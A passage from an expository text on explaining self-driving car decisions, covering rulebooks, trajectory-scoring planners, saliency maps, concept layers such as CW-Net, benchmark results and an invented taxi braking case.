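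A rulebook puts these rules in order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. A large violation of a low-ranked rule therefore never outweighs even a small violation of a higher one. The paper gives the example of an obstacle in the road and four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
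|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Avoiding a blockage ranks highest and a short path lowest. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car takes trajectory c, and the explanation is that keeping clear of the obstacle outranked staying in the lane. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car takes b. Developers may also leave the two rules unranked. The rulebook then permits either trajectory and provides no explanation for why the car took one of them.

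Writing down priorities exposes choices that a company might prefer to keep private. In one of nuTonomy's planning experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, and the car could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When the rulebook put avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and accepted the faster impact. An injured person's lawyer would learn a lot from that ranking. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

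### Scoring candidate trajectories

A rulebook ranks outcomes but leaves open how the car finds trajectories to rank. Many planners generate a set of candidates and give each a score. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built an unusually simple one called PDM-Closed. It works as follows:

1. It finds the lanes that lead to the destination and extracts their centre line from a detailed map.
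2. It forecasts the next eight seconds by assuming that every vehicle and pedestrian keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It creates 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, a metre to the left and a metre to the right.
4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, including the errors the car would make in following it.
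5. It scores each candidate for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and selects the highest score.
6. If even that candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds, it replaces it with an emergency stop.

The speed along each candidate comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following traffic that is more than twenty years old:

acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*m*/*s*)²)

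Here *a* is the acceleration limit, *v* the car's speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead, *m* a safety margin and δ an exponent that controls how gradually the car approaches its target speed. On an empty road the car accelerates until it nears its target speed. As the gap shrinks towards the margin, the last term grows and the car slows. Engineers choose *a*, *v*₀, *m* and δ by hand.

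A log of this planner would contain 15 rows, each with a forecast and a set of sub-scores. Without needing explanation labels, an investigator could see why the planner chose the candidate at 40% of the speed limit over the one at 60%, and could rerun the choice after changing one number.

### A decision tree that imitates a driving instructor

Fifteen rows of scores are no use to a passenger. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) looked for a more natural form of explanation by recording a driving instructor explaining his decisions as he drove around London. The three hours of video include 87 stops and 60 lane changes. The instructor usually said what he saw, then what he planned to do, and then added general remarks. He also made counterfactual comments, such as where he would have ended up if he had tried to pass a bus.

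To generate similar commentary, the researchers labelled video frames with what occupied the car's lane and the adjacent lanes, the state of the traffic light and the car's next planned action. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether the car would stop, move, or change lanes to the left or right. They used 80% of their 2,755 labelled records for training.

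To explain a prediction, the program looks at the trees that voted for the winning action and picks the one whose features recur most often among them. It then traces the path through that tree to the prediction, keeps the conditions that a separate importance measure rates highest, and puts them into a sentence template to produce explanations such as "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops" ("ego" is the car itself). For a counterfactual, it finds the nearest branch that ends in a different action and reverses the condition where the two paths separate. For example, the car would have moved if the light had been green and its lane had been clear.

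The forest predicted the correct action 75% of the time on the test set. When it was wrong, the program explained an action the car had not taken. In one clip, the car was changing lanes to the right, but the explanation was that it moved straight because the light was green. The researchers also showed twelve short clips to 20 people who drove in Britain. On average, 14 of the 20 rated the explanations for stops as fully correct, but only two or three did for changes to the right-hand lane. The researchers attribute the low ratings to the small number of lane changes in their data. One explanation for a move to the left was that the car planned to move right next, which does little to explain the move.

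These ratings measure how plausible the explanations are. Each branch of the tree is readable, but the tree was trained on labelled driving data from a human instructor, which included his surroundings and actions but not his reasons. Applied to a driverless car in the same way, it would produce post-hoc explanations, which could describe the tree accurately but misdescribe the car's planner. Using a random forest also weakens the claim to transparency, because many trees vote on the decision but the program takes its explanation from only one.

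### Reasons from the planner's own search

In *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022), Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues criticize an earlier decision-tree system from Omeiza's group because a substitute model can distort the causes of a decision. Their program, XAVI, instead takes its reasons from IGP2, a planner whose internal calculations people can inspect.

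IGP2 estimates where each nearby vehicle is probably going from its movement so far. It then simulates many sequences of actions, such as continuing, changing lanes or taking an exit, while the other vehicles follow paths drawn from those estimates. Each simulated run is given a reward that combines factors such as the time taken to reach the goal, ride smoothness and whether there was a collision. IGP2 chooses the sequence that does best on this reward.

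XAVI converts the statistics from this search into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by probabilities. A passenger might ask why the car changed lanes instead of going straight. XAVI calculates the likely outcome of going straight, then compares the expected reward components under the two plans:

Δ*R* = E[*R* | actual plan] − E[*R* | alternative plan]

*R* is the set of reward components and E means the expected value. The answer names the components with the largest differences as effects. To find causes, XAVI examines how the probabilities of the car's own actions change when another vehicle has a particular goal and path. It ignores a vehicle if every goal and path has the same effect on those probabilities. XAVI then builds the answer from a sentence template. In one scenario, a vehicle cut in front of the car and slowed to leave at a junction. XAVI's answer was that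 going straight would probably have taken longer because that vehicle was likely to move right and exit.

This is much closer to a faithful explanation than the instructor's tree, because the alternatives and their consequences come from the search that chose the manoeuvre. However, XAVI can still give the wrong cause. In the second test scenario, the car had to turn right to reach its goal, but XAVI's explanation was that going straight would not reach the goal because another vehicle was turning left. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that the other vehicle was not directly responsible; the road straight ahead led somewhere else. They also have no formal proof that XAVI is faithful to IGP2, though they argue that it neither adds information to the search nor removes any from the variables it covers.

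The team evaluated the system in two simulated scenarios, with ten runs each and no passengers, and compared the results with explanations from IGP2's developers. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by members of the same group, added a user study of a successor system. Participants rated its explanations as highly as good explanations written by other people, and the explanations increased their trust in autonomous vehicles. The tests of whether the system identifies the right causes matter more for accountability, because people can also trust a false reason.

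### Rudin's argument and the driving benchmarks

If readable planners can supply their own reasons, it's unclear why anyone would use an opaque one and explain it afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the general case against this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the people relying on it don't know where.

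Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, models can be interpretable without being less accurate. When data comes as meaningful features, such as age or number of previous offences, she finds that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. She accepts that interpretable models can take more work to build, but she thinks nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

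Driving offers a reasonable test of this, at least for planning. nuPlan is a public simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planner controls a car for 15 seconds and receives a score from 0 to 100. Dauner and colleagues ran planners on 1,118 scenarios. PDM-Closed scored 92 when the surrounding traffic reacted to the car and 93 when it didn't, while the best learned planner they tested scored 72 and 73. Even the old Intelligent Driver Model beat the learned planner, with 77 and 76. The learned planners were better at predicting the path a human driver would take, but this did not lead to safe driving. When a learned planner drifted slightly, its next prediction started from the wrong place and the errors accumulated.

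The result is less decisive than it looks. PDM-Closed scores its candidates with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own marking scheme, so it was practically optimizing for the exam. It cannot change lanes, and it did well partly because most nuPlan scenarios don't require that. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, therefore added obstacles, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes to create 80 harder scenarios. Selected results for reactive traffic were:

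| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | Rare scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules and scoring | 92 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP | Learned, with a learned cost function | 73 | 25 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

The rule-based planners still performed better, but none of these planners drove well. PDM-Closed scored zero at accident sites because it stopped behind the wreckage and stayed there. The highest score overall was 53, from a hybrid in which a language model chose a manoeuvre and PDM-Closed computed the trajectory. The hybrid scored 11 points more than PDM-Closed alone, but it added a component whose internal workings nobody can read. The gain also depended on which language model was used, since a version with GPT-3.5 scored only 40. Hallgarten and colleagues noticed that the language model's decision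 often contradicted its written analysis of the scene.

PDM-Closed's readability helped researchers diagnose one of its failures. It did worse than the simpler Intelligent Driver Model in scenarios with jaywalkers, and the researchers traced part of the problem to how far ahead it looked when comparing speeds, which was only two seconds in the version they tested. In two scenarios, a pedestrian who came within that range was already too close to avoid. An engineer can change that number and rerun the scene, whereas the same failure in Urban Driver would have taken much more research to investigate.

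Learned planners have since closed most of the gap on ordinary scenarios. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) reported the first learned planner to beat the best rule-based one on nuPlan, though it used a rule-based step to check its output. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network by trial and error in simulation and scored 91 in both kinds of traffic, a point or two below PDM-Closed. These results fit Rudin's argument fairly well, since choosing a readable planner meant losing no accuracy in 2023 and little or none two years later. They don't show that a company could replace an end-to-end model with rules without losing performance, because nuPlan gives every planner a perfect list of objects and a detailed map, which are the kind of meaningful features Rudin had in mind. A vehicle on the road has to get that list from cameras and other sensors, and nobody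 has written a short list of rules that recognizes pedestrians in an image.

### Where readable rules run out

The main limit of the methods in this section is that they need a list of objects. A rule can explain a plan given the scene that the perception software reported but, as in the Tempe crash, the log doesn't show why the software reported that scene. Concept layers, which build named ideas into a neural network, are one attempt to extend the explanation to perception.

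Rules also accumulate exceptions. RSS begins with one formula for a straight, single-lane road. At a T-junction, a car approaching from the side road seems to drivers on the main road to be moving sideways at speed, so the basic rule would make them slow down for a car that has to give way to them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add further definitions for intersecting routes, reaching their fifteenth by that point in the paper. nuTonomy's production rulebook had about 15 rules for a limited area. Its engineers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in roughly a dozen priority groups.

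Some rules in the rulebook system may not be readable, because developers can learn a rule's violation function from data. nuTonomy expected to do this for some lower-priority rules. People could still see how such a rule was ranked, but they couldn't read its meaning from the learned function.

Decisions based on weighted cost functions can also be hard to explain. An explanation from ranked rules can stop at the highest rule on which two trajectories differ, but every term in a weighted sum contributes to the result. Suppose that a planner adds up 20 terms and chooses a trajectory with a total cost of 41.2 over one with a total of 41.5. There may be no single term that explains the choice, and a slightly higher weight on comfort might reverse it. In one nuTonomy experiment, the car's path depended on a single constant that weighted turning against changing lanes late. An investigator can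 read such a constant in the code but still has to ask an engineer why it has that value, and that engineer may have left the company.

### The braking taxi

Suppose the taxi in the invented case used a planner like PDM-Closed and checked its distances with RSS. It was travelling at 40 kilometres an hour (11.1 metres per second). The log shows a pedestrian on the kerb with a speed of zero and, 12 metres ahead in the taxi's lane, a stationary car that did not exist.

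1. **What did the system register?** It registered both the pedestrian and the false car. The planner assumes that everyone keeps their present speed, so it forecast that the pedestrian would stay on the kerb.
2. **What did it choose, and over which alternatives?** The planner scored 15 candidates, found that even the best would hit the car within two seconds and made an emergency stop instead. Dauner and colleagues describe no scoring of the emergency stop itself, so the danger from the van behind would have played no part in that last step.
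3. **Which factor made the difference?** An engineer can delete the pedestrian from the log and rerun the planner, and the taxi still brakes. Without the false car, it drives on. PDM-Closed takes about a tenth of a second to make a decision, so this test costs almost nothing.
4. **Was the choice permitted, and whose responsibility was it?** With the earlier parameters, RSS requires a gap of 25.8 metres to a stationary car at this speed. Given what the perception software reported, the taxi was right to brake. The same formula requires the van to follow at least 18.1 metres behind if it was travelling at the taxi's speed, or 29.8 metres if its driver needed a full second to respond. A van that was closer would be at fault under RSS unless the taxi braked harder than 8 m/s².

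The answer to the last question could suit the taxi company, because the planner obeyed its rules, the van was too close, and every figure is open to inspection. But the passenger was hurt because the taxi braked for a car that was not there, and none of these rules covers whether the company should have put that perception software on the road.

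## Explanations read from inside the network: heat maps and concept layers

When a neural network makes the driving decision, no explicit rule explains it, so researchers have to look for an explanation in the network's internal values. From about 2017, they mostly did this by colouring the parts of a camera image that seemed to influence the output. The most thorough recent attempt, which researchers tried on a real car, adds a layer of named concepts to the network and makes the final decision depend on it.

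### Colouring the camera image

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from the pictures of a single front camera. The network divides each image into a grid of 200 locations and gives each location an attention weight:

α*ᵢ* = exp(*eᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*eⱼ*)

Here *eᵢ* is a score that the network computes from the contents of location *i* and from its memory of earlier frames. The weights add to 1. Before computing the steering, the network multiplies the data from each location by that location's weight, so a location with a weight near zero has almost no influence. The heat map consists of these weights, enlarged and blurred to cover the original image. The method needs only video and recorded steering, without explanation labels. Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving, mostly on highways in clear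 daylight.

A bright patch on the map doesn't prove that the patch influenced the steering, because the network has to give a location some weight before it can tell what is there. Trees and bushes light up, for instance, in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny therefore added a causal filter:

1. A program scatters 500 points over the image, more densely where the attention weights are high.
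2. It groups neighbouring points into clusters and draws an outline around each cluster.
3. It blacks out the pixels inside one outline and runs the network again.
4. If the prediction is no worse, it removes that region from the map.

The filter is a small counterfactual test that makes the map simpler and more faithful, but it has two weaknesses. A black patch on the road is unlike anything in the training video, so the steering may change because of the patch itself rather than what it covers. The filter also blacks out only one region at a time, which raises the two-arsonists problem again. If either of two lane markings is enough to steer by, blacking out one doesn't change the steering, and the filter may discard both.

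Attention does not always produce a useful map. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding the same kind of attention to another driving network, ChauffeurNet, produced "vague and verbose" maps that made the network no easier to interpret.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Gradient methods produce a heat map for a network that has no attention weights. They calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a network that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ from two pixels, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), and the pixel with the larger weight appears brighter. The many variants include Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the calculation, and Grad-CAM, which takes the gradient at a late layer of the network and marks whole regions instead of single pixels.

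Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what an image-classifying network has learned. In one check, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them, which could memorize those images but did no better than guessing on new ones. In both cases, a map that explains what the trained network learned should change a great deal.

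The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. Two other popular methods had mixed results. The positive and negative values in their maps soon lost any relation to the original map, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and involves no training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats a pass as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

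An investigator who sees a neat outline around the pedestrian in the taxi case should therefore be careful, because some methods highlight edges in the image and would produce the same outline for a network that had never been trained to drive.

Even a heat map that passes both checks shows only which parts of the image influenced the network, not how it interpreted them. If a pedestrian is highlighted, the network might have treated them as someone about to step out, as a fixed obstacle, or as a marker for the edge of the road. If bare tarmac is highlighted, the network might have detected an obstacle that isn't there, or it might only be using that part of the image to stay in lane. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) similarly argues that the heat maps from Kim and Canny's method may not satisfy an engineer developing the steering system.

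Newer work on heat maps routinely includes these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the layer-by-layer scrambling on a newer type of image classifier and finds that the maps change greatly, as they should. This removes one reason to distrust the maps, but they still mark only locations in the image.

### Redrawing the scene

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the original scene that shows the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. A program searches for it by solving

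minimize *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = the other decision

where *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one, *f* the driving network and *d* a measure of how much the two images differ. If the program may alter any pixel, it tends to find a faint pattern of noise that flips the decision and that no person can see. Researchers therefore make it search among images from a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures. OCTET, a method that Zemni and colleagues published in 2023, also separates the scene into objects, so that the user can restrict the search to moving objects or to changing their appearance.

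For the taxi, the output might be a picture of the same junction with the pedestrian half a metre further from the kerb, in which case the network would have driven on. This is easier to check than a heat map because it gives a condition under which the taxi would have behaved differently. However, several small changes may each be enough to alter the decision, and the program shows whichever it finds. The generative model may also alter a shadow or the colour of the road while it moves the pedestrian, and the viewer could attribute the different decision to the wrong change. *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars* (Kim and Joe, 2022) presents a simpler, related method that runs the network on modified copies of an image and compares the values in its last hidden layer, without looking for the smallest change.

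In 2026 researchers reported the physical equivalent of such an edit: removing a traffic cone from a test track.

### Putting named concepts inside a planner

The cone experiment was part of the work on the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers at MIT developed with the robotaxi company Motional. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the work. CW-Net has a concept layer, whose units represent named ideas such as "close to cyclist" and feed into the decision.

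Making a network drive through human-readable quantities had been expensive before. Kim and Canny cite an earlier system that computed features such as lane curvature and the distance to the car in front and then steered by those alone, at a cost of 40% or more in control accuracy. CW-Net starts instead from a planner that already works and changes only its last step. The original planner receives a list of objects and a map from the perception software, then does the following:

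1. It generates 146 candidate trajectories. A formula supplies 143 of them, and a network trained to predict traffic supplies three.
2. An encoder turns each candidate, together with the scene, into a string of numbers, *zᵢ*.
3. A reward layer turns each string into a score for how closely the candidate resembles human driving, which the planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving.
4. The planner selects the candidate with the highest score.

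Kenny and colleagues removed the reward layer and put two small neural networks in its place. The concept classifier *C* turns *zᵢ* into one value for each named concept. A new reward layer *R*′ then scores the candidate from those values and nothing else:

chosen trajectory = the candidate *i* with the highest *R*′(*C*(*zᵢ*))

The rest of the planner stays frozen. Training adjusts the two new parts to reduce the average of two errors, one for assigning the wrong concepts and one for choosing a different trajectory from the original planner. CW-Net thus learns to copy the planner, including its mistakes. This is desirable because an explanation is useful to someone riding in the car only if it describes the planner that is driving.

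The researchers trained two versions with different vocabularies:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving scenarios | 500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| The car's own movement | Left, right, straight, stop, slow | Stop, slow, fast |
| Road layout | Intersection | Intersection, stop sign, traffic light, pickup and drop-off zone |
| Other road users | Approaching stopped vehicle, close to another vehicle | Close to pedestrian, close to cyclist, following another vehicle |

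The concept labels are tags on types of scenario, so nobody had to write a reason for each scene. Some are plain thresholds. "Close to another vehicle" means within three metres, and "slow" in version 2 means between one and two metres per second. A program could work out labels like these from logged positions and speeds, although "approaching stopped vehicle" takes more interpretation. Because every scenario comes with 146 candidates, the two versions had 73 million and 438 million training examples. (MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives 130 million, which matches neither.)

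Adding the concepts barely changed driving quality. In the nuPlan simulator, CW-Net and the original planner differed by less than 1% on every measure. But the original planner did not drive especially well. When it started from a standstill, it avoided collisions in 81% of cases and covered 74% of the distance that a human driver had. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the Motional researchers, calls it an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. The result shows that a planner with a concept layer can match this one, but not whether it could match the best planners.

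The concept values were often wrong. On scenarios held back from training, average recall was 77% and average precision 23%, so the classifier usually detected a concept that applied, but most of the concepts it detected did not apply. The F1 score, which combines the two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for "slow" and close to zero for "close to cyclist". Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors are useful, because the planner may never have learned to distinguish a concept that the classifier can't pick out. The errors may also come from too few examples or a badly trained classifier, and the percentages on the screen look the same in either case.

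### The parked cars, the cone and the cyclist

Motional tested CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. A screen showed the concept values as percentages next to the detected objects and the planned trajectory. When unstaged surprises occurred, the researchers recorded what the driver believed before and after consulting the display.

In one test the car kept stopping just short of a pickup and drop-off zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, the value fell and the car set off. The explanation seems to have been right, but it did not come from the concept layer. For this test the team used an alternative design in which the concept classifier runs alongside the original reward layer without influencing the driving, so the driver saw a post-hoc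 explanation.

In the next case, the car reliably stopped beside a cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But shortly before each stop, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place, with almost the same pattern of speed and concept values. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had matched the place to training scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead. They call the explanation faithful even though it described the road incorrectly.

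Removing the cone ruled out the driver's theory but did not confirm the other one. Confirming it would have required holding the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" low, leaving the scene unchanged, and seeing whether the planner picked another trajectory. The concept also does not show what about that stretch of track resembled a stopped car. In the first version of the paper, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) conceded that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles those in the training data but not why.

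In the last case, the car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner could not receive data about cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit one. A separate backup system, which brakes when a collision is imminent, had stopped the car.

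Of the three cases, this one makes the best argument for CW-Net, because a passenger or regulator watching the car would have concluded that its planner dealt well with cyclists. It also shows a limit of the method, because the brake command came from outside the planner and no concept could have accounted for it. Tomov's statement about CW-Net, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", was therefore not true here. The near-zero reading was a warning, but the engineers still had to examine the planner's inputs to find the fault. A log entry from the backup system, recording when it braked and for which object, would have explained the stop more directly than the concept layer did.

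### What the explanations did for people

Track tests with a few drivers can't show whether other people would benefit, so Kenny and colleagues ran two studies with recordings. In the first, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched replays of the three track incidents. They judged two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the scene were different. They then watched the replays with the concept display and answered again. Beliefs about the reason improved for eight of the nine Motional staff and 27 of the 30 members of the public, and people whose beliefs improved also tended to predict better.

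These proportions are impressive but somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The researchers counted people as improved even if they only became more confident in the right answer or less confident in the wrong one. Nobody watched the replay twice without the concepts, so part of the gain may come from a second viewing.

The second study had a control group. The 99 participants watched 12 clips that Motional had filmed on public roads in Las Vegas, half of them showing surprising behaviour such as a stop for no reason. Of the participants, 51 saw the CW-Net display and 48, the control group, saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip the screen went dark and they answered yes-or-no questions about what the car had registered, why it was acting as it did and what it would do if something changed. The table gives the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations (Cohen's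 *d*). A positive number favours CW-Net.

| Questions about | Surprising clips | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| What the car registered | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why it acted | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What it would do if something changed | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three gains for surprising clips were statistically significant. The gain was largest on questions about what the car had registered, which the display comes closest to showing directly, and smallest for prediction, which a safety driver needs most. None of the differences for unsurprising clips was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and they conclude that the explanations did no harm in ordinary driving. But the difference of −0.51 is nearly as large as the gain in prediction, and a study of 99 people can't rule out that the display makes ordinary behaviour harder to understand. That possibility deserves more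 attention because most driving is ordinary.

The experimental planner was not safe enough for public roads, so a safety driver drove manually in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track. The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn from the display, but weaker evidence about how they would cope with a car that was driving itself. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, note that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and warn that a production display must not distract them.

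### Whether the named concepts make the decision

The claim that CW-Net is faithful rests on its architecture, in which the new reward layer receives only the concept values, so no information can bypass the concept layer. However, the concept values could still carry information that their labels don't describe. Because the reward layer uses exact numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, the value for "close to another vehicle" might vary slightly with the curve of a trajectory or with anything else that helps to copy the original planner.

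There is reason to suspect that this happens in CW-Net, which has to pick one of 146 trajectories with eight or ten concepts. If the concept layer passed on only whether each concept applied, many trajectories would get identical values and tie. Yet CW-Net drives almost exactly as the original planner does, even though most of the concepts it flags do not apply. Small differences between the layer's numbers must therefore help determine which trajectory it picks, and a label such as "intersection" doesn't describe those differences.

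Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured the problem in two simpler tasks, one with an aircraft following another in a simulator and one in a car-racing game. Julie Shah of MIT is a senior author of both this paper and the CW-Net paper, so the criticism comes partly from the same group. The researchers took matched situations that differed in one concept, such as a climb and a dive, swapped the concept values between them piece by piece and recorded how far each swap moved the output. They calculated each concept's share by dividing the size of its effect by the sum of all the effects, then added up the shares of the active concepts, those that applied according to the labels. They also built a modified design, CCW-Net, and measured it the same way.

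| Task | Share expected by chance | CW-Net | CCW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, two of four concepts active | 50% | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| Racing game, one of three concepts active | 33.3% | 33.1% | 89.8% |

CW-Net identified the concepts correctly at least 90% of the time in both tasks, but the active concepts had no more influence than the inactive ones. In the racing game, a display that read "turning left" would have described the scene accurately, even though two thirds of the effect on the controls came from "right" and "straight". A standard concept network showed the same weakness in a test on bird photographs, where 58% of its effect came from features the bird didn't have.

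A defender of CW-Net could object that an absent concept can be a good reason for a decision. A car drives on because no vehicle is stopped ahead, and the safety driver on the track learned most from a value near zero. Rountree and colleagues apply a strict standard, counting any influence from an inactive concept against a model, and they did not run the measurement on Motional's planner. But their results undermine the natural reading of the display, in which the highest percentage is the reason. The wiring guarantees only that the complete set of values determined the choice. The new reward layer is itself a neural network, so a person who has all the values still can't tell how much each one counted. CW-Net is therefore not transparent in the way a rule list is, because its one readable stage sits between two opaque ones.

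CCW-Net fixes much of this by representing each concept as a list of numbers that shrink towards zero when the concept is absent, so an absent concept adds almost nothing to the output. Extra training penalties also help, but the redesign accounts for most of the improvement. In the aircraft task, the improvement came with almost no loss of performance. In the racing game, both networks got round the track, but CCW-Net's average squared error in copying the original controls was 0.0419, about 28 times CW-Net's 0.0015. Some of CW-Net's precision may have depended on information that its concept names don't describe.

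### Who chooses the vocabulary

The network can explain decisions only through the concepts its developers chose. Version 1 of CW-Net, which produced the cone result, has no concept for pedestrians or cyclists. Version 2 has both but lacks "approaching stopped vehicle". Neither version has a concept for debris or for a vehicle close behind. If a planner with version 1 braked for a pedestrian, the pedestrian's influence would have to pass through the eight available concepts, and the screen might show "stop" or "close to another vehicle". "Stop" would not explain why the car stopped. Five of the eight concepts in version 1 describe the car's own movement, so a display that relies on them mostly repeats what the passenger can already feel.

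When Rountree and colleagues removed one concept from the aircraft vocabulary in their own tasks, the share of the active concepts in CCW-Net fell from 97% to between 80% and 95%, depending on the concept. Careless labels did more damage, lowering the share to 72% when a tenth of them were wrong. The accuracy of the concepts hardly changed, so a company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed. Labelling only a tenth of the data lowered the share by just four points. Buying a small set of careful labels may therefore be better than buying a large careless one, at least in tasks as simple as these.

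A maker also has a motive to leave out terms such as "phantom obstacle" or "sensor disagreement", because explanations that used them could be embarrassing. Kenny and colleagues suggest that future systems might discover concepts without human labels, which would make the list longer, but somebody would still have to name them. Regulators could instead require a minimum vocabulary, much as Censi and colleagues wanted public authorities to settle the most important priorities in a rulebook.

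The concept layer in CW-Net comes after the perception software, so it inherits that software's errors, as a rule-based planner does. Adding more concepts would not extend the explanation to perception. Kenny and colleagues expect the idea to work in end-to-end models too, where the concepts would depend more directly on the camera images, but their road tests used a modular system.

### The taxi's stop in heat maps and concept values

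Suppose the taxi in the invented case had a planner with a concept layer whose vocabulary included "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to pedestrian". As before, a pedestrian stands on the kerb and the perception software has reported a nonexistent car in the lane. The log shows 85% for the stopped vehicle and 60% for the pedestrian.

These values suggest that the planner treated the scene as if a stopped car were ahead. They don't show whether the perception software had reported such a car or the planner had only reacted as if it had, as seems to have happened beside the cone. The investigator needs the object list to tell which occurred. A heat map of the camera image would probably highlight the pedestrian and an area of the road, but the investigator would have to guess what each highlight meant.

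If the company saves the data, it has concept values and a score for each of the 146 candidates, whereas the passenger's screen shows only the winner's concept values. Comparing the winner with the best candidate that braked gently would show which values differed, but not which difference determined the choice. If a backup system applied the brakes, all 146 scores concern a decision that the taxi didn't carry out.

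The investigator can again delete the pedestrian or the false car and rerun the planner to find which factor made the difference. Rerunning it with the stopped-vehicle value held low and everything else unchanged tests whether that concept influenced the decision or merely appeared alongside it. Only a concept layer allows this test, and the resulting score can be meaningless if that combination of values never occurred in training. The 85% alone does not show that the concept influenced the decision, since the active concepts in Rountree and colleagues' tasks had no more than a chance share of the influence.

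Neither the heat map nor the concept layer shows whether the stop was permitted. The vocabulary has no concept for the van behind, and traffic law affects the scoring only through the habits of the drivers the planner learned to imitate. The most useful document for determining responsibility may be the table of concept accuracy that the developers compiled before the taxi went into service. It would show how often "approaching stopped vehicle" had activated with no vehicle there, and therefore what the company already knew about this error.

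## Models trained on scenes paired with human-written reasons

The safety driver in Motional's test car had to interpret a row of percentages on the concept display. A sentence is easier for a passenger to follow, and since 2018 researchers have trained neural networks to explain a car's actions in sentences. They collect driving videos, have people write down why the car did what it did, and use these examples to teach a network to produce similar reasons for new scenes.

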